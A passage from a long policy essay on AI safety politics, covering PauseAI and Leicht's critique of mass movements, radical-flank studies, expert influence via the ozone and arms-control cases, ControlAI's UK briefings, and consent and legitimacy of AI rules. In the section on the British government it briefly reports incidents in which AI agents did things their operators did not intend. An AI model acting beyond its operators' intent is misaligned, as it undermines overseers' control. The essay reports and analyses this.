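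A license also controls only the use of a name, so it can't change what members care about, and it doesn't bind the separate PauseAI US. One commenter said that the director of PauseAI US had repeatedly attacked him and other people in AI safety, and that neither organization would oppose this. Employees of PauseAI US defended telling people who join AI companies that doing so is morally wrong. Most of the public won't know that these are two organizations.

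There is a little evidence that PauseAI can recruit people with other grievances without giving up its demand for a pause. Many people joined its February march in London because of present harms, and da Rui and Fournes say that these marchers came to support a pause on their own at an assembly afterwards. But da Rui and Fournes are not neutral, and people who stay for an assembly after a march are probably open to persuasion. PauseAI has since used the gateway argument in its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job," which will bring in more of the people Leicht is worried about.

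PauseAI's nonpartisan stance is partly a defense against capture by a party. There is some evidence that the group practices it, since panelists from four political families spoke at the Brussels conference. But PauseAI is still small, and politicians from different parties might stop sharing a stage with it if one of their parties started winning votes on the issue.

### Support that looks manufactured

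Leicht argues that when the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in 2025, senators believed the opposition to it was genuine. In his view, a politician cares less about the votes of 5,000 activists than about the wider public mood they seem to reveal. If donors paid to organize the activists, the activists reveal much less about that mood.

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that voters in the state care about AI. All the numbers here are invented. If voters do care, there is an 80% chance of a flood of letters, and if they don't, the chance is 10%. When the letters arrive, the senator should raise the estimate to 77%:

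0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.77

Now suppose a well-funded group is organizing letters, so that the chance of a flood of letters is 90% if voters care and 60% if they don't. The same flood should then raise the senator's estimate of the chance that voters care to only 39%. The senator would also have reason to discount letters from people who had never heard of the group, and this is the harm that worries Leicht most.

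The investor Marc Andreessen has already dismissed efforts to tell the public about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money," Transformer reports. PauseAI could best answer this charge with a large number of paying members, which it doesn't yet have. Staying out of mass politics wouldn't remove the problem, because some of the same donors also fund the experts who brief officials.

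### Whether radicals hurt moderates

Leicht also fears that a movement's worst behavior would discredit the experts. Most people know little about AI safety, so a reckless protest might be the first thing they hear about it. The radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's extreme wing on its moderates. It is positive if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, and negative if people blame them for what the radicals do.

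Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether a radical group changes support for a moderate one in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. In one, participants read about an animal rights group that either marched peacefully or used radical tactics, blocking traffic and pouring blood and entrails on meat trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group. People who had read about the radical tactics supported the moderate group slightly more, as did people in a second experiment on climate groups. Support for the moderate climate group averaged 73 after radical tactics and 69 after peaceful ones, a gap of about one seventh of a standard deviation. Radical aims mostly didn't have this effect.

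Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their setup favored a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other and could easily compare them. Voters may hear about a firebombing one month and an AI safety think tank the next, and remember only that both involved people worried about AI.

Other studies suggest that radicals help moderates only in some conditions. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that a radical climate group increased support for a moderate one only if the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals instead of endorsing them. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from experiments on a British campus food campaign and an American campaign against fracking. A 2025 review, summarized in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found effects in both directions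 and concluded that harm to moderates is more likely when radicals use violence.

The evidence conflicts on how extreme protest affects support for the cause itself. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), extreme actions such as blocking highways reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that such tactics also reduce support for climate policies. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme protests hurt the activists' reputation but made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act.

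Studies of real campaigns are somewhat more reassuring. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* found that the British group's disruptive protests drew attention to new oil and gas licenses without turning the public or policymakers against climate targets. The effect on support for the wider climate movement was less clear. Scientists may not lose credibility by campaigning, either. *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) found that modest activism made people trust them more, though such activism is very different from an attack on somebody's house.

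PauseAI bans illegal acts, and its leaders promise to disown anyone who advocates violence and to refuse alliances with them. This is the best supported of its replies to Leicht, because the Austrian experiment found that active distancing worked. PauseAI and others in AI safety condemned the April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public chat server. Expert groups can also distance themselves from violent rhetoric. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI labs. He said he regretted the language.

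Leicht accepts that moderates can benefit if the public sees them as clearly separate from the radicals. He doubts this is possible in AI safety, where campaigners and experts share donors and often know each other. None of these experiments was about AI, and none told participants that the same people were funding both groups.

### Leicht's predictions after a year

| What Leicht expected in September 2025 | What had happened by December 2026 |
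|---|---|
| The movement would be well funded and gain support | PauseAI nearly ran out of money, but gained many sign-ups after the September resignations |
| Its demands would go out of date | PauseAI still demanded a pause, and no treaty negotiations had tested that demand |
| Other causes would take it over | Candidates mostly talked about data centers and prices, while November's London march was still about a pause |
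| Genuine support would look manufactured | Opponents made the accusation, but politicians in both parties still turned against data centers |
| Experts would lose credibility | Senior US officials took warnings about AI more seriously than before |

Leicht's prediction about capture was the most accurate, although it came true more in election campaigns than in PauseAI. His warnings about manufactured support and discredited experts have not yet come true. But the movement was tiny for most of this period, so 2026 is weak evidence of what a large one would do.

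In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht doubted that catastrophic risk would become a big political issue, because he saw little chance of a frightening warning that stopped short of disaster. The September resignations were at least partly such a warning, and politicians reacted within hours. But few people based their vote on AI in November, which fits his view better. Leicht also observed that officials as senior as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were already worried about AI's hacking abilities, without pressure from any movement.

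### Narrow groups instead

Leicht would prefer many small organizations, each speaking for people with a specific stake in AI. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Unions could campaign on jobs in the same way, and artists on copyright. A group with one narrow aim is harder to capture, and its mistakes are less likely to damage AI safety experts because the public doesn't associate it with them.

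This plan suits the way issue publics form, because artists and nurses already have organizations and members, while people who fear extinction mostly don't. Such groups have also shown that they can block proposals. In his later essay, Leicht writes that the fights over state AI laws drew in everyone from Nashville artists to people who feared extinction. Their shared dislike of the proposal was enough to defeat it, though they had little else in common.

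It is much harder to see how they would win a law on catastrophic risk. Leicht, in objecting to a broad coalition for a pause, told ChinaTalk that people who fear for their jobs mainly want to stop companies from deploying AI everywhere, and might not mind if developers went on building stronger models internally. A union that won limits on deployment would serve its members well but leave the catastrophic risk in place.

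Narrow groups can also be accused of manufacturing support. If donors who fear extinction paid for a children's charity or an artists' campaign because it might slow AI down, and a journalist found out, the group would look more deceptive than PauseAI, which is open about its aim. The plan is safest when these groups raise their own money and choose their own demands. But then they can't be relied on to ask for testing or licensing of the most capable models, and the experts would have to do that.

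## How experts change policy without a mass movement

Experts have sometimes persuaded governments to adopt demanding rules that no mass movement had drawn up. People who share Leicht's objections to a movement hope to get testing or licensing rules for advanced AI in the same way. Political scientists have studied how such experts succeed. Two of their best-known cases, the ozone layer and nuclear arms control, also concerned disasters that lay mostly in the future.

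### What an epistemic community is

An epistemic community is a network of recognized experts who share beliefs about a problem and its remedy and whom governments consult. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, gives four criteria. Members share:

1. values that give them a reason to act;
2. beliefs about what causes the problem and what different policies would do about it;
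3. standards for judging evidence;
4. a practical policy project, which they pursue because they think it will make people better off.

Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if the evidence undermines their beliefs about causes, whereas a lobby that hires experts keeps lobbying whatever they find. In the politics of whaling, he distinguishes the biologists who studied whales from the industry's managers and from the environmentalists who campaigned against the industry. Members of a profession share training and knowledge, but not necessarily values or a project. Economists are a profession, for example, while a group of Keynesians promoting particular policies could be an epistemic community. Members of a social movement share values but need no expertise, and they may disagree about what causes the problem.

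Experts gain influence when officials face an unfamiliar technical problem and do not know which policies would work, or even which outcome would suit them politically. Officials then turn to experts, who explain the causes and rule out some options. If officials accept the explanation, it changes what they think their country's interests are. Some of the experts then take jobs in ministries and international bodies, where they write their view of the problem into rules and routines.

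This process often starts only after a crisis, because officials don't always notice how little they understand. They can also turn to experts to support a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it fails. Haas finds that when experts split into rival camps, politicians tend to decide on political grounds.

The evidence for this theory shows that experts can change policy, but not how often they do. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that most of the research consists of single case studies of scientists. Researchers looking for expert influence are also more likely to choose cases where experts had influence.

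### Quiet politics usually favors business

When few voters follow an issue, experts can influence policy more easily, but so can companies. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules, so politicians had little reason to master the details. They deferred to corporate managers, who knew the subject, lobbied steadily and often helped draft the rules. The managers usually got what they wanted. They had much less influence over executive pay once voters were angry about it.

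Anyone who wants AI policy to be made quietly therefore has to explain why safety experts would out-lobby AI companies. British records suggest they would struggle. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-writer, counts 314 documented meetings about AI between ministers at the lead department and companies or their allies from late 2024 through 2025. That is almost nine times as many as those ministers held with everyone else. ControlAI, the nonprofit that briefs legislators on extinction risk, had no meetings with them. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and the writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, but they took the figures from official disclosures.

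The US Senate's 2025 rejection of a ban on state AI rules fits Culpepper's account too. The ban was in a long budget bill that few voters would have read, but it failed once opponents drew attention to it.

Low attention can also help safety if the government is already convinced. In October 2026 the British government proposed new powers over AI developers in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026) complains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government proposed them at the last substantive stage, leaving Parliament probably one day to examine them. Haas's essay offers some support for this approach. One study he introduces found that economists planning the postwar economy could agree only on subjects outside the main political fights.

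### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer.

Scientists agreed on the basic chemistry long before they agreed on the size of the danger. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that about 16% of ozone would eventually be lost, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. In 1985, British researchers reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. Negotiators officially set this finding aside because nobody had yet proved that CFCs were responsible, but it made the danger much harder to dismiss.

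In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Atmospheric scientists and their allies at NASA, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the United Nations had made the case for cuts. Haas notes that even industry scientists stuck to their findings when these hurt their employers' immediate interests. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to a complete phaseout and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it.

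DuPont, the largest producer, gave up its opposition at fairly little cost. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the replacements. It had stopped looking for replacements around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed in 1986, so replacing CFCs became feasible partly because the company expected to have to do it.

The public influenced ozone policy without a mass movement. American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half after the 1974 warning, before the US banned most CFC sprays in 1978. After the ban, American companies that had already adapted had a reason to want foreign competitors to face the same limits. In Britain, whose government had resisted deep cuts, Friends of the Earth organized a boycott, and the main aerosol makers agreed in 1988 to stop using CFCs.

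These people put pressure on companies by switching to another deodorant, and they gave up almost nothing by doing so. Someone who stops using a chatbot loses a useful tool, and the developer can still train the next model.

### Nuclear arms control

In the late 1950s a group of American physicists, economists and strategists worked out a theory of how enemies could make nuclear war less likely. If each side's weapons could survive an attack, neither would gain by striking first. Missile defenses could be dangerous, because a country that expected to block retaliation might be more tempted to attack. The US and the Soviet Union could both be safer if they agreed to limit such defenses.

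In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argues that this epistemic community played a key role in creating the international practice of arms control. Leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so the experts' models shaped their expectations. Leaders have no experience of an AI catastrophe either, so experts' models can shape their expectations in the same way.

The experts also had unusually good access to policymakers. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became President Kennedy's science adviser, and others took posts at the Pentagon. American and Soviet scientists discussed the ideas at private conferences. When the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against missile defenses to the Soviet premier in 1967, the premier was indignant at the idea that defending one's people could be wrong. Five years later the two countries signed the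 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defenses.

Public fear helped the experts twice. Protests about radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1968 and 1969, residents of suburbs around Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to the army's plans to put nuclear-armed defensive missiles near their homes. Scientists who opposed the system on strategic grounds spoke at their meetings. President Nixon moved the planned sites away from the cities, and the program survived in the Senate in August 1969 only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

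Most of these residents were probably protecting their neighborhoods, much like today's opponents of data centers. Their anger gave critics of missile defense an opening in Congress, so a local grievance can help experts even if the protesters don't come to share their views. But moving the sites removed the grievance without ending the program, which was limited only by an agreement with the Soviet Union.

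Supporters of both treaties had to satisfy the military. To win the Joint Chiefs of Staff's support in 1963, Kennedy promised a vigorous program of underground tests. The 1972 agreements left both countries free to put more warheads on each missile, and both did.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI is a lobby that tells legislators what experts have said, and doesn't fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Its *Campaign Statement*, which it asks legislators to sign, begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It adds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

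lgonza classes signing this statement as a high commitment, which seems too generous. A legislator can sign without personally predicting extinction or supporting any particular bill, and a Labour member is only asking the government to do what the party's own manifesto promised.

The recruitment was still impressive. ControlAI began in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and about three staff on the campaign. By May 5, 2026, it had 125 signatures. Of these, 93 came from Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Roughly 46 of the 650 members of the Commons, or 7%, had therefore signed. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians it met who had not already backed the campaign signed afterward. In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and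 global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at "more than 125."

Public pressure contributed little. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures.

lgonza finds that ControlAI signed up legislators faster than most of eight other British campaigns. But signatures are only a step toward a law. Friends of the Earth's campaign for the 2008 Climate Change Act, one of the eight, got about 200,000 people to write to their representatives and won its law in three and a half years.

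ControlAI's supporters have since raised the subject in Parliament several times:

| When (2026) | What ControlAI's supporters did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January | Held two debates in the House of Lords | One peer urged the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat |
| March | Proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency | The government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" in September |
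| September 8 | Introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in the UK | The government called it the wrong approach |
| September 11 | More than 70 legislators asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill | The government did not support it |
| November 19 | Ben Lake, who had signed the statement, secured a debate on regulating advanced AI | It was the first on the subject in the Commons chamber |

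The Lords speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports the letter to Burnham, whose signers included 15 former ministers. The bill's sponsor, Alex Sobel, is a Labour backbencher, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes the November debate.

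So the briefings won attention, but the government turned down the specific proposals that came out of them.

### Why the British government changed its tone

The government did grow more worried over the same period. In December 2025, the minister responsible for AI, Narayan, wrote in a reply titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, and left it to the government's AI Security Institute to gather evidence. On November 30, 2026, Burnham said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and plans for an international "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

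This sequence closely matches Haas's account, with the AI Security Institute in the role of the experts. Officials were uncertain at first. In September, Narayan told Parliament about several incidents that summer in which AI agents had done things their operators did not intend (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). The public resignations from AI companies began the next day. Burnham's office attributes his warning to conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies, and doesn't mention ControlAI. In its letter to him, the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

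ControlAI may still have made the speech more likely. It had briefed the prime minister's office and given it a draft bill, and more than a hundred legislators had already taken a position when the incidents happened. But the incidents and the institute's advice might have led to the same speech without ControlAI.

Burnham's government has also cautiously started to legislate. According to Smith, the October amendment would let the government inspect AI companies and penalize those that refused to test their models. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower aim of learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Later regulations would settle the details after consultation with industry, a process in which Culpepper would expect companies to do well.

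### Four conditions for success

Two successes can't prove which conditions experts need, but four stand out in both.

| Condition | Ozone | Nuclear arms control | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | On the chemistry, though not on the amount | Within an influential group, with some prominent dissenters | On neither the likelihood nor the remedy |
| Access | Scientists inside US agencies and the UN | Posts in the White House and the Pentagon | A British institute that advises the prime minister, but companies meet ministers far more often than safety groups do |
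| Feasible remedy | Substitute chemicals within a few years | Limits on missiles that satellites could count | Testing and incident reports, but no proven way to control much more capable systems |
| Weak or compensated opponents | A small part of DuPont's business, and aid for poorer countries | Other weapons programs for the military | Companies whose main business is advanced AI |

AI does worst on expert consensus. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median researcher put the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at about 5%, and more than a third put it at 10% or higher. Risks that high would justify strict rules in most industries, but these estimates come from personal judgment, not an agreed method. Ozone researchers who disagreed about the size of the loss could measure chlorine in the atmosphere, but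 AI researchers have no accepted test for whether a future system will escape control. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of the House of Commons, reports continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Ministers seem to disagree too. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

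Many of the best-informed experts work for the companies that governments would regulate. Their employers gain if these experts play the danger down, but may also gain if they exaggerate it, since a warning can advertise a product's power or lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. An official who can't tell whether these experts are understating or exaggerating the danger has reason to discount everything they say. Government testers can help if the companies show them their strongest models. Researchers who resign to speak also help, because giving up their pay makes them more believable. Industry scientists in the ozone case gained credibility in a similar way, by contradicting their employer's interests.

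The available remedies are modest. Governments can require tests and incident reports now, and these may catch some dangerous models. The British government rejected a proposed AI kill switch because the same systems could remain available or be developed elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That objection applies to most national limits on AI development. Expected regulation could speed up the search for safety methods, as it did for CFC substitutes, but DuPont knew roughly what kind of chemical it needed, while AI safety researchers have a less clear target.

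Opponents of AI regulation are harder to win over with concessions than DuPont was. DuPont could afford to lose a product that brought in 2% of its money, but OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving up the systems they exist to build. AI companies are not united, and supporters of regulation outspent the industry's super PACs in 2026, but the industry can still spend large sums against regulation. Governments could offer companies public contracts, protection from some lawsuits or a single set of rules in exchange for outside testing. Such offers might win support for licensing, but they would hardly make up for a ban on the next generation of models.

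Expert agreement in one country would not be enough for a treaty either. Haas stresses that the balance of power between states limits what experts can achieve. The arms control experts needed Moscow to accept their theory, and Burnham's proposed compact needs the consent of the governments of countries with leading AI companies. His office lists guardrails covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. None of them would ban superintelligence, although more than 70 legislators had asked him to support a ban.

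## Legitimacy and durability of AI policy made without public mobilization

The British government may soon have new powers over AI companies that Parliament has examined for about a day and few voters have heard of. People can object separately that such a policy is illegitimate, meaning that the government had no right to make it that way, and that it may not last. A policy can last without public involvement, as central banks' control of interest rates has for decades, and a law that voters fought hard for can still be repealed after the next election.

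### Input and output legitimacy

Fritz Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) treats legitimacy as whatever gives people a moral duty to obey government decisions they disagree with. Input legitimacy comes from government by the people, in which decisions start from what citizens want. Output legitimacy comes from government for the people, in which decisions serve their common interest and solve problems they can't solve alone or through markets.

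AI rules that experts and ministers work out between themselves have weak input legitimacy. They could have strong output legitimacy, because nobody can escape an AI catastrophe by choosing different software. Scharpf later wrote that he would give output legitimacy priority, since solving problems that people can't escape individually is the basic justification for government. But output legitimacy in his sense also requires courts, individual rights and officials who answer to voters, so that governments don't abuse their power.

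Nobody can see whether a policy has reduced the risk of extinction, so a government that bases its legitimacy on results alone is asking people to trust its judgment. Public consent therefore matters more here than in aviation safety, where people can count the crashes.

### The consent argument

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first. Häggström objects that AI companies put eight billion people at risk and ask almost none of them. His argument has roughly five premises:

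1. Building ever more capable AI exposes everyone to a serious risk of death.
2. Nobody may expose people to such a risk without their consent.
3. Asking each person is unworkable, because a single refusal would stop the project.
4. A democratic decision by a well-informed public is the nearest workable substitute.
5. The public has made no such decision.

If all five are true, companies shouldn't continue, and governments shouldn't let them, until the public has agreed.

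The risk must be serious for consent to be needed, because people impose tiny risks on each other all the time, for instance by crossing the street. Häggström puts the current risk from AI at 10% or more, but the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023 would be more than enough to count as serious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for AI's benefits. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98³⁵), and people who agreed to the first release would not have agreed to the other 34.

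The second premise is too strong. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and most people accept this because nearly everyone benefits from road transport and legislatures set the speed limits. The risks of AI might be acceptable on similar terms if its benefits were widely shared, but someone would still have to agree to those terms on the public's behalf.

In medicine, informed consent includes the right to refuse. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that consent without this right shouldn't be called informed consent. But if everyone could veto any large engineering project, there would be none, so Häggström settles for collective consent.

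Collective consent is the most debatable step, because it lets a majority accept a risk for everyone else. Scharpf argues that majority rule is hard to justify on input grounds unless the majority also cares about the minority's welfare. A majority that accepts a risk of extinction at least shares the danger. But the benefits are less equal, so a dying patient or a large shareholder may want to take a gamble that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse.

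It is also unclear whose majority should count. Scharpf was writing about decisions made in one country that affect people in another, who had no vote on them. The US has about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out about 96% of the people at risk. A mass movement in one country can't solve this problem either.

The last premise is the easiest to defend. Häggström thinks democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was the central issue and voters understood it. The 2026 midterms didn't meet that standard, since candidates mostly talked about data centers and prices. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent.

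The consent argument applies less directly to safety policy than to the companies, because a rule that only reduces a danger needs less consent than the decision to create it. But most safety rules also allow some risk. If a licensing agency approved every model with less than a 1% estimated chance of catastrophe, it would be deciding how much risk everyone must bear. A long pause could also lead to deaths by delaying medical treatments. So experts can reasonably design safety tests without asking the public, but they have a much weaker claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

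### Representatives, polls and urgency

Defenders of quiet policymaking can reply that voters already consent through the people they elect. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni's *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU* summarizes Scharpf's view that all advanced industrial democracies delegate constitutional rulings, central banking, criminal prosecution and technical administration. AI regulation could be delegated in the same way. But legislatures usually set a central bank's goal in public and can change it if the results are bad, whereas they couldn't correct an AI policy mistake that killed everyone.

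In Britain, the argument from representation favors regulation, because Labour promised binding AI rules in its manifesto. That gives the government a better mandate to pass such rules than not to. The mandate is still weak, because a manifesto contains hundreds of promises and few people voted Labour for this one.

Polls are another possible source of consent. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, which counts against any claim that the public has accepted the risk but doesn't show that they agree to a particular law. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how people might judge different proposals. A patient who consents to surgery has heard the risks and knows they can refuse, whereas people answering a poll usually know little about the policy and can't stop it. Their answers can support the more modest claim that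 most people wouldn't reject the policy.

Urgency justifies some decisions. For example, a minister may have to shut down a dangerous AI system before there is time for a debate. But it doesn't justify a company racing because its rivals are, since the race is part of the danger. It also doesn't justify making emergency rules permanent. A legislature could have such rules expire after a year unless it votes to renew them.

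Governments can also consult the public before an emergency. The forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that ordinary people set limits on emergency action in advance and judge afterward whether officials acted legitimately. Specialists would still diagnose the incident, because that takes speed, technical knowledge and sometimes secrecy.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes that AI chatbots first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from the technology and what it should never do. This could produce a draft set of principles within months. Online discussions, national assemblies and finally a global assembly would then revise the draft if time allowed.

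The plan's weakness is that AI companies would run the first consultation on how to govern AI. Landemore acknowledges that the companies' users may not represent humanity and that the models summarizing the answers are not value-neutral. It would be worse if a company used a model to guess what people would say. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticize such simulations in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

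### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected residents to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Unlike a march or a petition, it includes people who had no previous interest in the subject, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants public consent without a mass movement.

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland agreed on 20 proposals about AI, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The proposals centered on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. A university research center organized the assembly with the University of Geneva, and no government had promised to follow its advice.

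An assembly of 40 randomly chosen residents can misrepresent the public by chance. If 60% of residents supported a rule, there would be about a 7% chance that fewer than half of the assembly did. With 150 members, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Many people also decline invitations to real assemblies, which can make the members less representative.

Even a perfectly representative assembly shows only what the public might conclude after studying a question, not that the public agrees. Most people will never have heard the evidence or had a vote. News of an assembly may help a little. People Powered's research summary *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies* reports that people who merely learn about one can come to trust government and their fellow citizens more.

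Assemblies also have trouble getting politicians to act. President Emmanuel Macron promised to put the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "unfiltered" to parliament or a referendum, but the bill that went to parliament contained fewer than half of them, according to DW. *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* found, however, that the government eventually implemented 20% of the recommendations as written and another 51% in modified form. But the government preferred incentives to regulation, which is discouraging for AI safety, where most of the serious proposals are regulations. *Ensuring citizens assemblies land*, an article in the British local government magazine The MJ, counts more than 200 assemblies and juries on climate and nature in five years, and says their recommendations too often have little effect.

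Ireland came closer to real consent when it changed its abortion law. A citizens' assembly recommended ending the near-total ban, and about 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. But campaigners had pressed for that change for decades. The assembly helped politicians decide what to propose but didn't replace the movement.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a worldwide assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. They argue that companies and countries would each prefer a shared slowdown to racing, but race because they doubt that others will hold back. Outside inspectors could check who was slowing down, but all sides would also need a witness they trusted, a role Landemore and Tang want the assembly to fill. The assembly would also give people outside the US and China a say, but it would depend on those two governments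 choosing to listen.

### Why some reforms last

The political scientist Eric Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), followed American reforms after they had passed. Public attention fades at that point, while the groups that lost keep lobbying. In his account, reforms last when they change politics itself, so that repeal would hurt people who can fight back. They do this in several ways:

- They create beneficiaries. Medicare, the US health program for older people, was running within a year of its passage in 1965, and retirees have defended it ever since.
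- They lead companies to invest. Once power companies had bought and sold permits for the pollution that causes acid rain, many had a stake in keeping the market going.
- They replace old institutions. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it also abolished the board that had protected them from competition.

A reform that does none of this can erode without anyone repealing it. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed loopholes in exchange for lower rates, but legislators could still hand out tax breaks. Kamarck recounts in *Reinventing Reform*, her review of Patashnik's book, that by 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which weakened or reversed the reform.

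Few people would notice benefiting from an AI safety law. Patashnik and Zelizer argue in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that people who each gain a little from a reform rarely organize to defend it. The law's defenders would more likely be auditors, government testers, and companies that have already paid to comply and don't want cheaper competitors. They could make the law durable without a mass movement, but they might also defend their fees and jobs after the tests had stopped catching dangerous models.

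### What happened to AI policies

| Policy | The public's part | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Little in making it or defending it | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI systems, 2024 | Civil society groups lobbied for the law and against the delay, without mass pressure | They will start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
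| Proposed ten-year US ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Callers, artists, child safety groups and populist conservatives opposed it | The Senate removed it by 99 to 1 in July 2025 |
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2025–26 | Favorable polls and some advocacy, but no mass campaign | California's is in force, and the other two start in January 2027 |

Transformer cites Biden's executive order and the EU law as examples of fragile insider successes. The order was vulnerable mainly because a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature, as Trump did on his first day in office. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, which gave no large group a benefit it would miss.

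The repeal arguably had more input legitimacy than the order. The Republicans had promised it in their 2024 platform and then won the election, though hardly anyone voted for them because of that promise. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to test models, survived with a new name and a changed mission. As Patashnik would expect, an institution with staff and working relationships was harder to remove than a reporting rule.

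The delay in Europe fits his theory. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were originally due to start in August 2026 or August 2027. Nobody had yet benefited from them, and many companies had not finished preparing. Governments and companies wanted more time, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The law's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which are more relevant to catastrophic risk, had already started in 2025.

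The EU amendment that postponed these duties, which few voters were following, also banned AI apps that make fake nude images of real people. Such images, especially those made with Grok, had been widely covered in the news and had provoked public outrage.

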